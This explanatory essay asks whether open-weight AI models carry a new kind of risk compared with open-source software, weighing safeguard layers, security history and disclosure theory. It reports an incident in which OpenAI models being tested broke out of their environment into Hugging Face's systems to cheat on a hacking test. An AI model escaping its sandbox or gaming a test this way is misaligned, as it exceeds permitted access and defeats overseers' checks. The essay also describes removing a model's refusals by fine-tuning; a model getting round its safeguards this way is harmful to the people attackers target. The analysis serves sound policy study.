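# Do open-weight AI models carry a kind of risk that open-source software did not?

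## What is published, and where the safeguards sit

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The practice takes its vocabulary, many of its licences and much of its justification from open-source software, where programmers release human-readable source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. The distinction between the two terms has since blurred. People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), said that "open source" in AI mainly means open weights. It also reported, citing China's industry ministry, that people around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times.

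The alternative to an open-weight model is a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer. Everyone else uses it through an app or an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers.

### Source code, programs and weights

A programmer writes source code as text, with names and comments that other programmers can follow. A compiler translates it into a compiled program, a file of machine instructions that a computer can execute but that people can decipher only slowly. If you have the source code, you can find the line that checks a password, change it and compile the program again. You can still run and copy the program with only the compiled file, but altering it takes patience because it is hard to tell what each part does.

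Nobody writes a model's weights. The developer chooses an architecture (the layout of the calculation) and runs a training procedure over an enormous body of text, which nudges billions of numbers up or down until the outputs improve. What comes out is a very large file of numbers, plus a fairly small amount of ordinary code that does the arithmetic. That code is readable, but it explains almost nothing about how the model behaves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and no line among them reads "decline to write malware". (The Chinese company Moonshot AI put this model's weights online in early November 2026, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).)

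The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel, developers can study its code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the compiled version from the source. Large language models acquire their behavior in training, often in ways nobody can predict or explain, and even their creators find it hard to reproduce the result of a training run.

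So downloaded weights are closer to a compiled program than to source code, because you can run, copy and change them but can't read them. They are at least as opaque as a compiled program, but arguably a good deal easier to redirect. To change a compiled program on purpose, you have to understand the part you are changing, whereas you can change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the behavior you want. The training procedure finds which numbers to adjust, so you need examples and computing power but don't need to know what any particular number does.

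### Open weights and open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licences, does not accept that open weights amount to open source. Its software definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, it was unclear what that form would be for a trained model. The organisation consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries before its board approved an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

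Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To provide these freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer can withhold data that the law prevents it from sharing, such as medical records, but must describe that data fully. Releasing only the weights does not meet the definition, even if they are labelled "open source weights".

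Few well-known models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, all of them research models. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked components or had an incompatible licence. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry a licence it approves, but a permissive licence alone does not mean that a model meets the definition. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence.

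Some developers think the definition requires the wrong things. People who want to change a model almost always start from its weights rather than retrain it from scratch, so the weights (plus some fine-tuning code) look like the preferred form for making changes. The Open Source Initiative partly concedes this, saying that training data is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify a trained model.

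Risk depends less on what a release is called than on what it contains. An open-weight release usually withholds the parts that would help an outsider work out how the model came to behave as it does. It includes the weights, which are all anyone needs to run the model and retrain it, for good purposes or bad. Full openness would not change this, because it grants the freedom to modify the system "for any purpose, including to change its output", which covers training away its refusals. It also allows anyone to use the system without asking permission, which leaves no room for checking who the user is. The Open Source Initiative treats the responsible use of AI as a separate discussion.

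### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone wants ransomware tailored to a particular hospital's network, and tries a closed model through its API.

Before any text reaches the model, the developer can check the user's account. The account may hold only an email address and a payment card, or the developer may ask for proof of identity, a practice banks call "know your customer". An input filter, often a smaller model, then scores the request for signs of misuse and blocks it if the score is too high. A request that passes the filter reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model starts to comply anyway, an output filter scores the answer and can cut it off.

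The developer also keeps logs of API use. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single message would, such as a user asking for ransomware in twenty innocent-looking pieces, and the developer can then ban the account. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can tighten the filters or retrain the model, and everyone who uses the API gets the new version. The developer can also restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

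Engineers call this stacking of imperfect protections defence-in-depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice matters less if the next slice covers it. But in the developers' own tests from 2024 and 2025, attackers given ten tries at a prompt injection (an input crafted to get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded about half the time. On a live service, though, each try is also logged against the attacker's account.

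Now the same person downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists two commands. One installs vLLM, a program for running models, and the other loads the weights and starts a server. The server takes requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, except that the address it answers at is the user's own machine. The ransomware request goes there, and this is what it meets:

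| Layer | Where it runs | On the downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Input filter | Developer's servers | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Trained refusal | Inside the weights | Still there, until someone trains it away |
| Output filter | Developer's servers | Gone, unless the user installs one |
| Monitoring | Developer's servers | Gone; any logs belong to the user |
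| Ban | Developer's servers | No account to close |
| Later update | Developer's servers | Optional; the old copy keeps working |

The refusal behavior trained into a model is the only safeguard contained in the weights. A publisher can package filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing because an honest business that runs the model will probably want them. But anyone who doesn't want the filters can easily turn them off.

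The weights can also be safer because the model never learned a dangerous skill. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had cut hacking data before it released the weights. Someone who wants to misuse a model without the skill has no refusal to remove and must supply the missing knowledge instead. Enough fine-tuning can overcome either safeguard, though the effort required may be very different.

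### What editing the weights removes

Editing an open model's weights removes its built-in refusals, the only layer of safeguards that comes with the download. A content filter on an API is a separate program that runs on the developer's servers and is never downloaded. The common phrase "strip the safeguards" wrongly suggests that editing the weights also removes filters and monitoring. Even careful work can blur this distinction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, gives content filters as an example of "built-in safeguards".

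The external safeguards are gone as soon as a user downloads the model. This takes no skill or money, and better training cannot prevent it. Removing the model's refusals takes a further, deliberate step, which better training might make harder.

A closed model can also lose its refusals, because some developers let customers fine-tune their models through an API. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the studies in which researchers broke down a model's safeguards by fine-tuning used this kind of service. But the customer still has an account, and the developer can still filter and log what the altered model produces.

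Many people who use an open-weight model rent access from a hosting company instead of downloading a copy. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists more than a dozen hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro besides Moonshot itself. A host can check accounts, run filters and ban people, just as the developer of a closed model does, which may well restore most of the missing safeguards for the ordinary user. But each host decides which safeguards to apply, and a user who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another or download the model.

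### Who publishes the strongest models, and what they run on

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among the large ones, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The firm's *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") uses a different measure, an index built from nine sets of tests, and gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points and DeepSeek's model 33. The best American model on that index is Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, with 31, and Mistral Large 4, from France, has 26. Companies may have commercial reasons to release weights. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days, and Krywko (2026) suggested in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could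 spread the model well beyond the company's own machines.

A large model needs data-center hardware to run. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and AMD ran a single copy on eight of its MI355X data-center chips. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for serving the model to many users, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells such hosting. Few individuals own such hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

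Smaller models can run on personal computers. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b ran on a consumer graphics card, according to a comparison quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), and by November 2026 Willison had Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, running on a laptop. How much capability a user loses by choosing a small model depends on the test. In August 2026, the small Qwen model scored within one point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on one index (Willison, 2026). On the version of that index in use by November, it scored 20, against 32 and 33 for later models from the same two developers.

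Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, likens open-weight AI to open-source software. The drawback it names is that publishing the weights removes the possibility of gatekeeping. Open-source software never had gatekeeping to remove. A compiler runs without checking who is using it, and a free network scanner works as well for an intruder as for the network's owner. AI models do have protections, and the developers of closed models rely on them, but someone who downloads a model's weights gets almost none of them. This may be a new class of risk, or it may be the old risk of freely available tools, with a more capable tool.

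## What would count as a new class of risk

Calling a risk "new" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the harm is new because nobody could cause it before. It can also mean that a familiar harm now comes about through a different mechanism. Or it can mean that the harm and the mechanism are both old, but there is now so much more of the harm that a policy which used to be right no longer is.

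Criminals were using ransomware to lock hospitals out of their own files long before anyone could download a capable language model, so writing ransomware with a model's help does not create a new harm. If the model plans and carries out the break-in for someone who could never have managed it alone, that is a new route to the same harm. If the number of people who can do this then grows from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, that is a new scale, and a health service that used to treat attacks as rare emergencies would have to plan for weekly attacks.

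New harms are harder to find. One candidate is serious damage that nobody intended. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Morris worm, a self-copying program that clogged thousands of computers in 1988, apparently by accident, is a partial precedent. OpenAI's models were also closed, so if this kind of damage is a new harm, it comes with capable AI in general, although a developer can at least shut down a model that runs on its own servers.

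### What the two sides compare

In much of the public argument about open weights, one side compares open-weight models with closed models and the other compares them with open-source software, so the two sides are answering different questions.

In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (2023), David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, made one of the fuller cases against releasing powerful models. He wrote that the threat "lies in the ease of their misuse" and gave nine reasons why bad actors would prefer a model they can download. These include the lack of monitoring and the ability to remove refusals, fine-tune the model for abuse, and produce as much as the hardware allows. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw also cannot recall the copies, which makes the release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". The other reasons are that bad actors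 could use open models to profile targets, remove watermarks, design dangerous materials, and find attacks that also work on closed models.

Nearly all of these are new routes to old harms, and in each case the safer alternative is a closed product such as ChatGPT. It is just as hard to monitor the use of ordinary open-source tools, prevent their modification, limit their outputs or recall them. So the list gives good reasons to think an open-weight model is riskier than the same model behind an API, but it mostly leaves open whether the model carries a different kind of risk from open-source software. Harris, a long-time participant in the open-source movement, also concluded that almost every rule worth applying to open models makes sense for closed ones too.

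In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix built by large technology companies. He wrote that Linux had succeeded because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and eventually more secure. As for deliberate misuse, he thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to hold off small attackers. That argument depends on the defenders using their advantage. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

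In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares a model to a hammer. Ng argues that no toolmaker can rule out every injury, and that the good or harm a hammer does depends mostly on how responsibly people use it. Ng still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. The comparison is a fair answer to the view that a model is harmful in itself. It is less useful for judging the scale of harm, because a hammer adds little to what its owner already knows how to do.

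Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made the comparison with software most prominently. In July 2026, while Washington officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, he posted an open letter signed by 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the signatories warned Washington not to over-restrict the technology in the way some people had feared for open-source software in the 1980s. Huang's own security argument is that a world which depends on one model has "one single point of attack" (quoted in TweakTown). On 1 December he told House members that researchers can use open models to evaluate AI systems and their safety, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models*.

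Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company "has never advocated for a ban" and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He is concerned about open models that do have such capabilities, because it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them or "monitor their usage" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily give defenders an advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

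Huang and Amodei both oppose a ban, but they disagree about whether the good record of open-source software is still a useful guide to open-weight models once they pass some level of capability. Their disagreement is about scale, and evidence could settle it.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold, while Nvidia gains from every new model that needs chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that open models also protect Nvidia from depending on a few very large customers who might design their own chips. Zuckerberg said openly in his letter that Meta did not earn its income by selling access to models.

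Ng accuses the closed developers of stoking fear to get rules that would hold back their competitors. Uren relays a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's denial unless the lobbying comes from others. But a company's interests don't reliably predict its position. OpenAI sells closed models but signed Huang's letter after first holding back, and Nvidia was putting $10 billion into Anthropic, as The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

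### Dangerous software that was already public

To judge whether open weights carry a new class of risk, it helps to know how much harm public software has already caused.

Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts email, in 1991. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition, and officials feared that criminals and hostile states would use it to hide from investigators. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters printed the source code as a book, which the export rules did not stop, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later edition back into a working program. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its restrictions. Criminals did take up encryption, but so did banks, shops and nearly everyone with a phone.

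Metasploit can be used to commit a crime, whereas PGP can only be used to hide one. HD Moore released the first version in 2003 as a collection of exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw in another program. The user picks an exploit and what should happen once it succeeds, enters the target's address and runs it. The toolkit is meant for testers whom companies hire to attack their own networks, but criminals and spies use it too. The security company Recorded Future tracked more than 10,000 servers that attackers used in 2020 to control infected machines. Metasploit accounted for 10.5% of them, according to Cyware's *Top Penetration Testing Toolkits Abused by Cybercriminals*. Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing kit, accounted for 13.5%. Selling Cobalt Strike instead of publishing it did not keep it away from attackers, who can steal such software or crack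 trial versions.

Three people wrote Mirai in 2016 solely to hijack internet-connected cameras and routers and use them together, as a botnet, to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. The software took over devices by trying about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. At the end of September, after a huge attack on the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, one of the creators posted the source code on a hacking forum. Within weeks other people were running their own versions. In October one of these botnets hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day. The three creators pleaded guilty in 2017, but new botnets have continued to use their code.

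Nobody could take any of these programs back after release, stop other people from changing them, or see who was using or misusing them. These problems are therefore old, and they can't by themselves make open weights a new class of risk.

Mirai also comes close to fitting the new-scale meaning. Flooding a website was an old technique, but the size of the attacks and the number of people who could launch them eventually changed policy. Legislators could no longer do anything about the code, so they regulated the devices it targeted. California from 2020 and the United Kingdom from 2024 barred manufacturers from shipping connected devices with one shared default password.

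### How attackers reuse public tools

Security researchers have argued for years about public attack tools, much as people now argue about open weights. Critics say the tools save attackers from having to develop their own, while supporters say they train defenders and show them what to expect. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, reported that very little evidence existed for either view.

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, looked for open-source attack tools inside malware. Litvak compiled each of the leading tools under many different settings to generate all the patterns of machine code it could leave in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples, according to Litvak's *The OST map*. A match meant that someone had built the public tool into their malware. Litvak checked 80 projects this way against thousands of samples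 that security companies had already tied to known groups, and added 29 script-based tools from those companies' reports, according to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129 tools, not the 109 that these figures add up to.

Groups at every level of skill used the tools, from ransomware gangs to government agencies. They most often adopted remote access tools, which give an attacker control of a distant machine, and memory injection libraries, which insert malicious code into a running program. The Daily Swig reported that Litvak sorted the attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. The middle tier consisted of criminals who could adapt the tools, and the top tier consisted of groups that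 integrated them smoothly into their own. Turla, a group in the top tier, had used Metasploit to begin its intrusions for two years. If an attempt failed, investigators found only a generic toolkit that anyone might have used.

The tools were popular, with two exceptions. Attackers seldom used the public password-stealing tools, because underground forums offered better ones. They also rarely used tools with complex features that took real understanding to operate, even when those tools were obviously powerful.

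Litvak's study is good evidence that attackers use public tools heavily. It is weaker evidence that publication makes the world less safe, because it measures adoption and does not show which attacks would never have happened without the tools. Reuse also exposed some attackers. Intezer searched for one public memory-injection library and found samples of Lazarus group malware that security products were almost entirely missing. The Daily Swig described Litvak as "somewhat ambivalent" after the project, and Litvak said that hard data on the benefits was still lacking.

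### An argument in four premises

A case for novelty needs something that PGP, Metasploit and Mirai did not already have. It can rest on four premises:

1. A release hands over general capability, not one tool.
2. The safeguards that the developer relied on do not survive the release.
3. Attackers gain much that they could not get otherwise.
4. Defenders cannot repair the targets in time.

The argument for a new class of risk needs all four conditions. Without general capability, an open-weight model would be another hacking tool like Metasploit, though perhaps a better one. If users couldn't remove the safeguards, publishing a model would be much like offering it through an API. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the release would add little harm. And if defenders could repair the targets quickly, the danger would be real but brief, as it is when someone publishes an exploit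 for a flaw that everyone patches the same week.

The older cases meet some of these conditions and not others:

| | General capability | Developer's safeguards lost | Large gain for attackers | Repair too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | No, it encrypts | None to lose | Some, for people with messages to hide | No targets to repair |
| Metasploit | No, it runs a stock of exploits | None to lose | Saves labor, but rival kits exist | Often, where owners patch late |
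| Mirai | No, it floods websites | None to lose | Yes, for copycats | Yes, many devices kept their factory passwords |

Mirai greatly helped attackers, and nobody repaired its targets in time, so neither of those conditions is new. None of the three cases involved general capability or the loss of safeguards.

The loss of safeguards matters because developers count on them when deciding what is safe to offer. A company may judge that a model which can help with break-ins is acceptable to sell, since filters and account bans will catch most of the abuse. That judgment no longer holds if the company publishes the weights. A model that has lost its refusals is no more dangerous than if it had never had them, and Metasploit never had any. But software developers never had to revise their judgment in this way, because a program was equally open to misuse whether people bought it or downloaded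 it.

Each premise after the first has at least some support. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded that some common safety measures "do not reliably work" once the weights are widely available. Uren cites a British government finding that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so attackers' gain may be short-lived. People who repair software often can't keep up with the flaws already reported to them, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

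If all four premises held, they would establish a new route to harm and a new scale, but not a new kind of harm. They also wouldn't settle how to respond. The Stimson Center accepts that powerful hacking models will spread, so it argues that time and money would be better spent repairing weak systems than restricting the models. Legislators reached roughly the same conclusion after Mirai.

### Whether a model supplies the skill

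The premise about general capability combines breadth with skill. Breadth alone matters little, because an attacker who wants ten kinds of tool can already download ten. Skill matters more. Metasploit will run an exploit, but it won't show an attacker which machine on a hospital's network is worth attacking, or what to do when the exploit fails for a reason that isn't in the manual.

Litvak's finding about complex tools suggests that this shortage of skill has held attackers back. Powerful tools were public and free, but most attackers avoided them because they were hard to use. That difficulty worked as a kind of safeguard, and it didn't require anyone to run a server. Litvak advised researchers to make the tools they publish more complicated, ZDNet reported.

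An AI agent (a model set up to run programs, read the results and choose the next step) weakens that safeguard, since it can work through a difficult tool's documentation and try again when a command fails. Attackers can combine AI with existing tools. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, since updated), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists an AI-assisted breach of the Mexican government's infrastructure in which the intruder also used publicly available tools. In cases like this, the old toolkits become more dangerous because the person using them needs less skill.

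The July break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence. As Ng described, the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and obtained some datasets and credentials. OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they were roughly like an open model with its refusals removed. But they were also more capable than any open model of the time, and one was unreleased. Uren expected open models to reach that level before long. The incident shows that a model can supply most of the skill for a serious intrusion, but it does not show that anyone could download such a model in July 2026.

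The change since 2023 is still large. That year, one of Harris's students took 15 minutes to install an uncensored version of Llama 2 on a laptop, and its answers to questions about bombs and mass killing were "compelling, if not fully coherent". A model like that could give bad advice about an attack but could not carry one out.

A model may also leave less evidence than the older tools. Litvak's method works because a public library puts recognizable code into everything built with it. A model can write different code for each target, so a defender who has studied one attack may have no pattern to search for in the next. The risk would then differ in mechanism as well as degree, although the code models write may turn out to have recognizable patterns too.

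A developer can also try to leave out a dangerous skill while keeping a model's other capabilities. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how fully a developer can separate the two, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and system administration with a different aim.

An obvious objection is that general-purpose tools are not new. A compiler will build any program, including ransomware, and a search engine will find instructions for all sorts of crimes. Both make attackers more productive, but hardly anyone thinks publishing a compiler was a mistake.

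The search engine is a poor comparison because it is a service. The company that runs it can log searches and remove results, so it has more in common with a closed model than with a downloaded one. The compiler is a better comparison, since anyone can keep a copy and nobody watches how they use it. A compiler can build many kinds of program, including ransomware, but someone who knows how to write the code must do so first. A model can replace many kinds of human work. When it runs as an agent, the user can state a goal and leave much of the planning, writing and correcting to it.

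This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the difference absolute. Compilers also replaced some skilled work, since programmers had previously written machine instructions by hand, and Metasploit let people run exploits they could not have written. A person with a downloaded model still has to choose a target, get the hardware, remove the model's refusals and notice when the agent has gone wrong, and a ransomware gang also has to collect its money without getting caught. The skill a user still needs depends on the model and has been falling quickly. A comparison with compilers that was fair for a 2023 release may therefore not be fair for a current one, even though the files look much the same and the licence may not have changed.

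## Why open source code was thought to help defenders, and whether weights share the reasons

Programmers publish source code knowing that criminals can read it too. Many accept this because they expect defenders to gain at least as much. If that expectation also held for weights, releasing them would bring some benefit to set against the loss of the developer's filters and monitoring.

### The case for open code

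The oldest argument comes from military ciphers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six principles for a good cipher system. One, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), was that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, has to stay hidden. Any secret can leak, so a system should have few of them, and they should be easy to replace. An army can issue a new key much faster than it can redesign its cipher system.

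Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy has the system, which is different from telling them to publish it. But a designer who assumes this loses little by publishing the system and gains reviewers.

A downloaded model has no secret key, and its refusals are in the same file that the attacker holds, so they are the sort of protection Kerckhoffs told designers not to rely on. His principle also counts against closed models, whose developers rely on keeping one very large secret, the weights. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't change them to shut the thief out, as an army can change a stolen key.

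Kerckhoffs explained why publishing a design need not hurt, and the programmer Eric Raymond explained why publishing code might help. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond described how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project and summed up the method as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds pointed out that the person who finds the problem is often not the one who understands how to fix it, and that finding it is harder.

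In Raymond's account, having many testers helps because they have different habits and tools, so a bug that baffles one may be easy for another. Torvalds also passed fixes on quickly, sometimes releasing more than one version of the kernel in a day, which kept people from working on problems that someone else had already solved. Raymond's main evidence was that bugs had not made Linux unusable, even with so many people changing it. But he was writing about bugs in general. Most bugs annoy users, who then have a reason to report them, while a security flaw may annoy nobody until someone exploits it.

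### Anderson's proof that openness makes no difference

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought both camps were asking the question the wrong way. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he showed that under some standard assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

If testers find each of a program's many bugs at random, at its own average rate, then a bug with rate *r* survives *t* hours of testing with probability e^(−*rt*), so the bugs that show up most often tend to be removed first. Half an hour of testing removes most of the bugs that show up every ten minutes, and a million hours removes most of those that show up more often than once in a million hours. Together, the remaining bugs make the program fail at a rate of roughly *K/t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. In the simplest case, a program tested for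 10,000 hours will run for about 10,000 hours between failures.

Now hide the source code, and suppose this makes every bug five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours achieve only what 2,000 hours would have achieved with the source. More bugs remain, and somebody with the source could find one in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and needs five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. If hiding the code makes bugs λ times harder to find, the attacker's search slows by a factor of λ and the effective testing time shrinks by the same factor:

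(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K/t*

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's paper, lists the conditions for this equivalence. There must be enough bugs for averages to be meaningful. The bugs must be independent and follow the same statistical distribution, people must find them at random, and someone must fix each bug as soon as it is found.

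Anderson did not think real systems met these conditions, and he meant the proof to show which departures from them matter. One is slow repair. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported it. A very large number of rare bugs also favors attackers. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, with roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

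The proof also requires both sides to search by the same means, a condition that a model release can easily break. If a developer tests a model's refusals only by typing prompts and then publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model, which is faster than prompting. In the example above, this is like testing without the source and then giving it to the attacker, who needs 2,000 hours instead of 10,000. The developer can narrow that gap by trying to fine-tune the refusals away before release.

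### Swire's two questions

Peter Swire, a law professor, began with a contradiction. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and got four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
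|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* illustrates the military case with a base that hides its booby traps. A hidden trap works well the first time. Secrecy is much less useful for mass-market software, because attackers can easily probe their own copy again and again, learning something each time. Secrecy makes more sense where probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless", according to *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's CITP.

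In Swire's model, the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better defenses, and spreads those defenses to other people. Swire thought at least one of these assumptions often fails in practice, so secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates think. Disclosure works best when a system has many scattered users and nobody can alert only the friendly ones or order every user to upgrade.

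Swire was writing about disclosing facts about a defense. Publishing weights gives people a working system, which attackers can use against targets unrelated to the developer, so how much the release helps them depends on what the model can do. A weak model probably belongs in Swire's public domain category. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also useful to the people who protect them, so it belongs under information sharing, where disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. Swire's table alone can't show which effect is larger.

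### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ

This theory assumes that somebody reads the code. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections to websites, shows what can happen when almost nobody does. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, which the other computer repeats back. The sender states the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

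The Heartbleed bug went out in an OpenSSL release in March 2012 and stayed there for two years, until a Google engineer and a Finnish company found it independently within two weeks of each other. Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the code, but none took the time to review it after release. Robin Seggelmann, the programmer who accidentally introduced the bug, also said that too few people were scrutinizing OpenSSL, according to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014).

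The repair was simple, since the new version discards any message whose stated length exceeds its actual length. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked how the patch spread. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. All of the top 500 had the patch within 48 hours of the announcement. 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable after two days, and 3% after almost two months. The first attempted attacks in the researchers' traffic records came within a day of the announcement.

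A server that had leaked its key needed a new key as well as the patch. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Schneier nevertheless judged that the actual damage had been minimal, though restoring security had been expensive.

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, lasted longer. Log4j is a free library that programs use to record what they are doing. Anyone who got the right line of text into a program's records, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the server fetch and run code of their choosing. The feature responsible dated from 2013, and an engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw in November 2021. The maintainers published a fix within about two weeks, then had to correct it.

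The harder task was to find all the copies. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, and many owners did not know it was there, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a US government panel that investigated the episode. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, as reported in iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*. The CSRB expected unpatched copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

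Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately hid a backdoor in XZ, a compression library, after helping to maintain it for about two years. The backdoor could let an intruder into servers through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a distant machine. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on his test systems were using too much processing power. He traced the problem to XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), about five weeks after 5.6.0 came out and before most stable systems had adopted either version.

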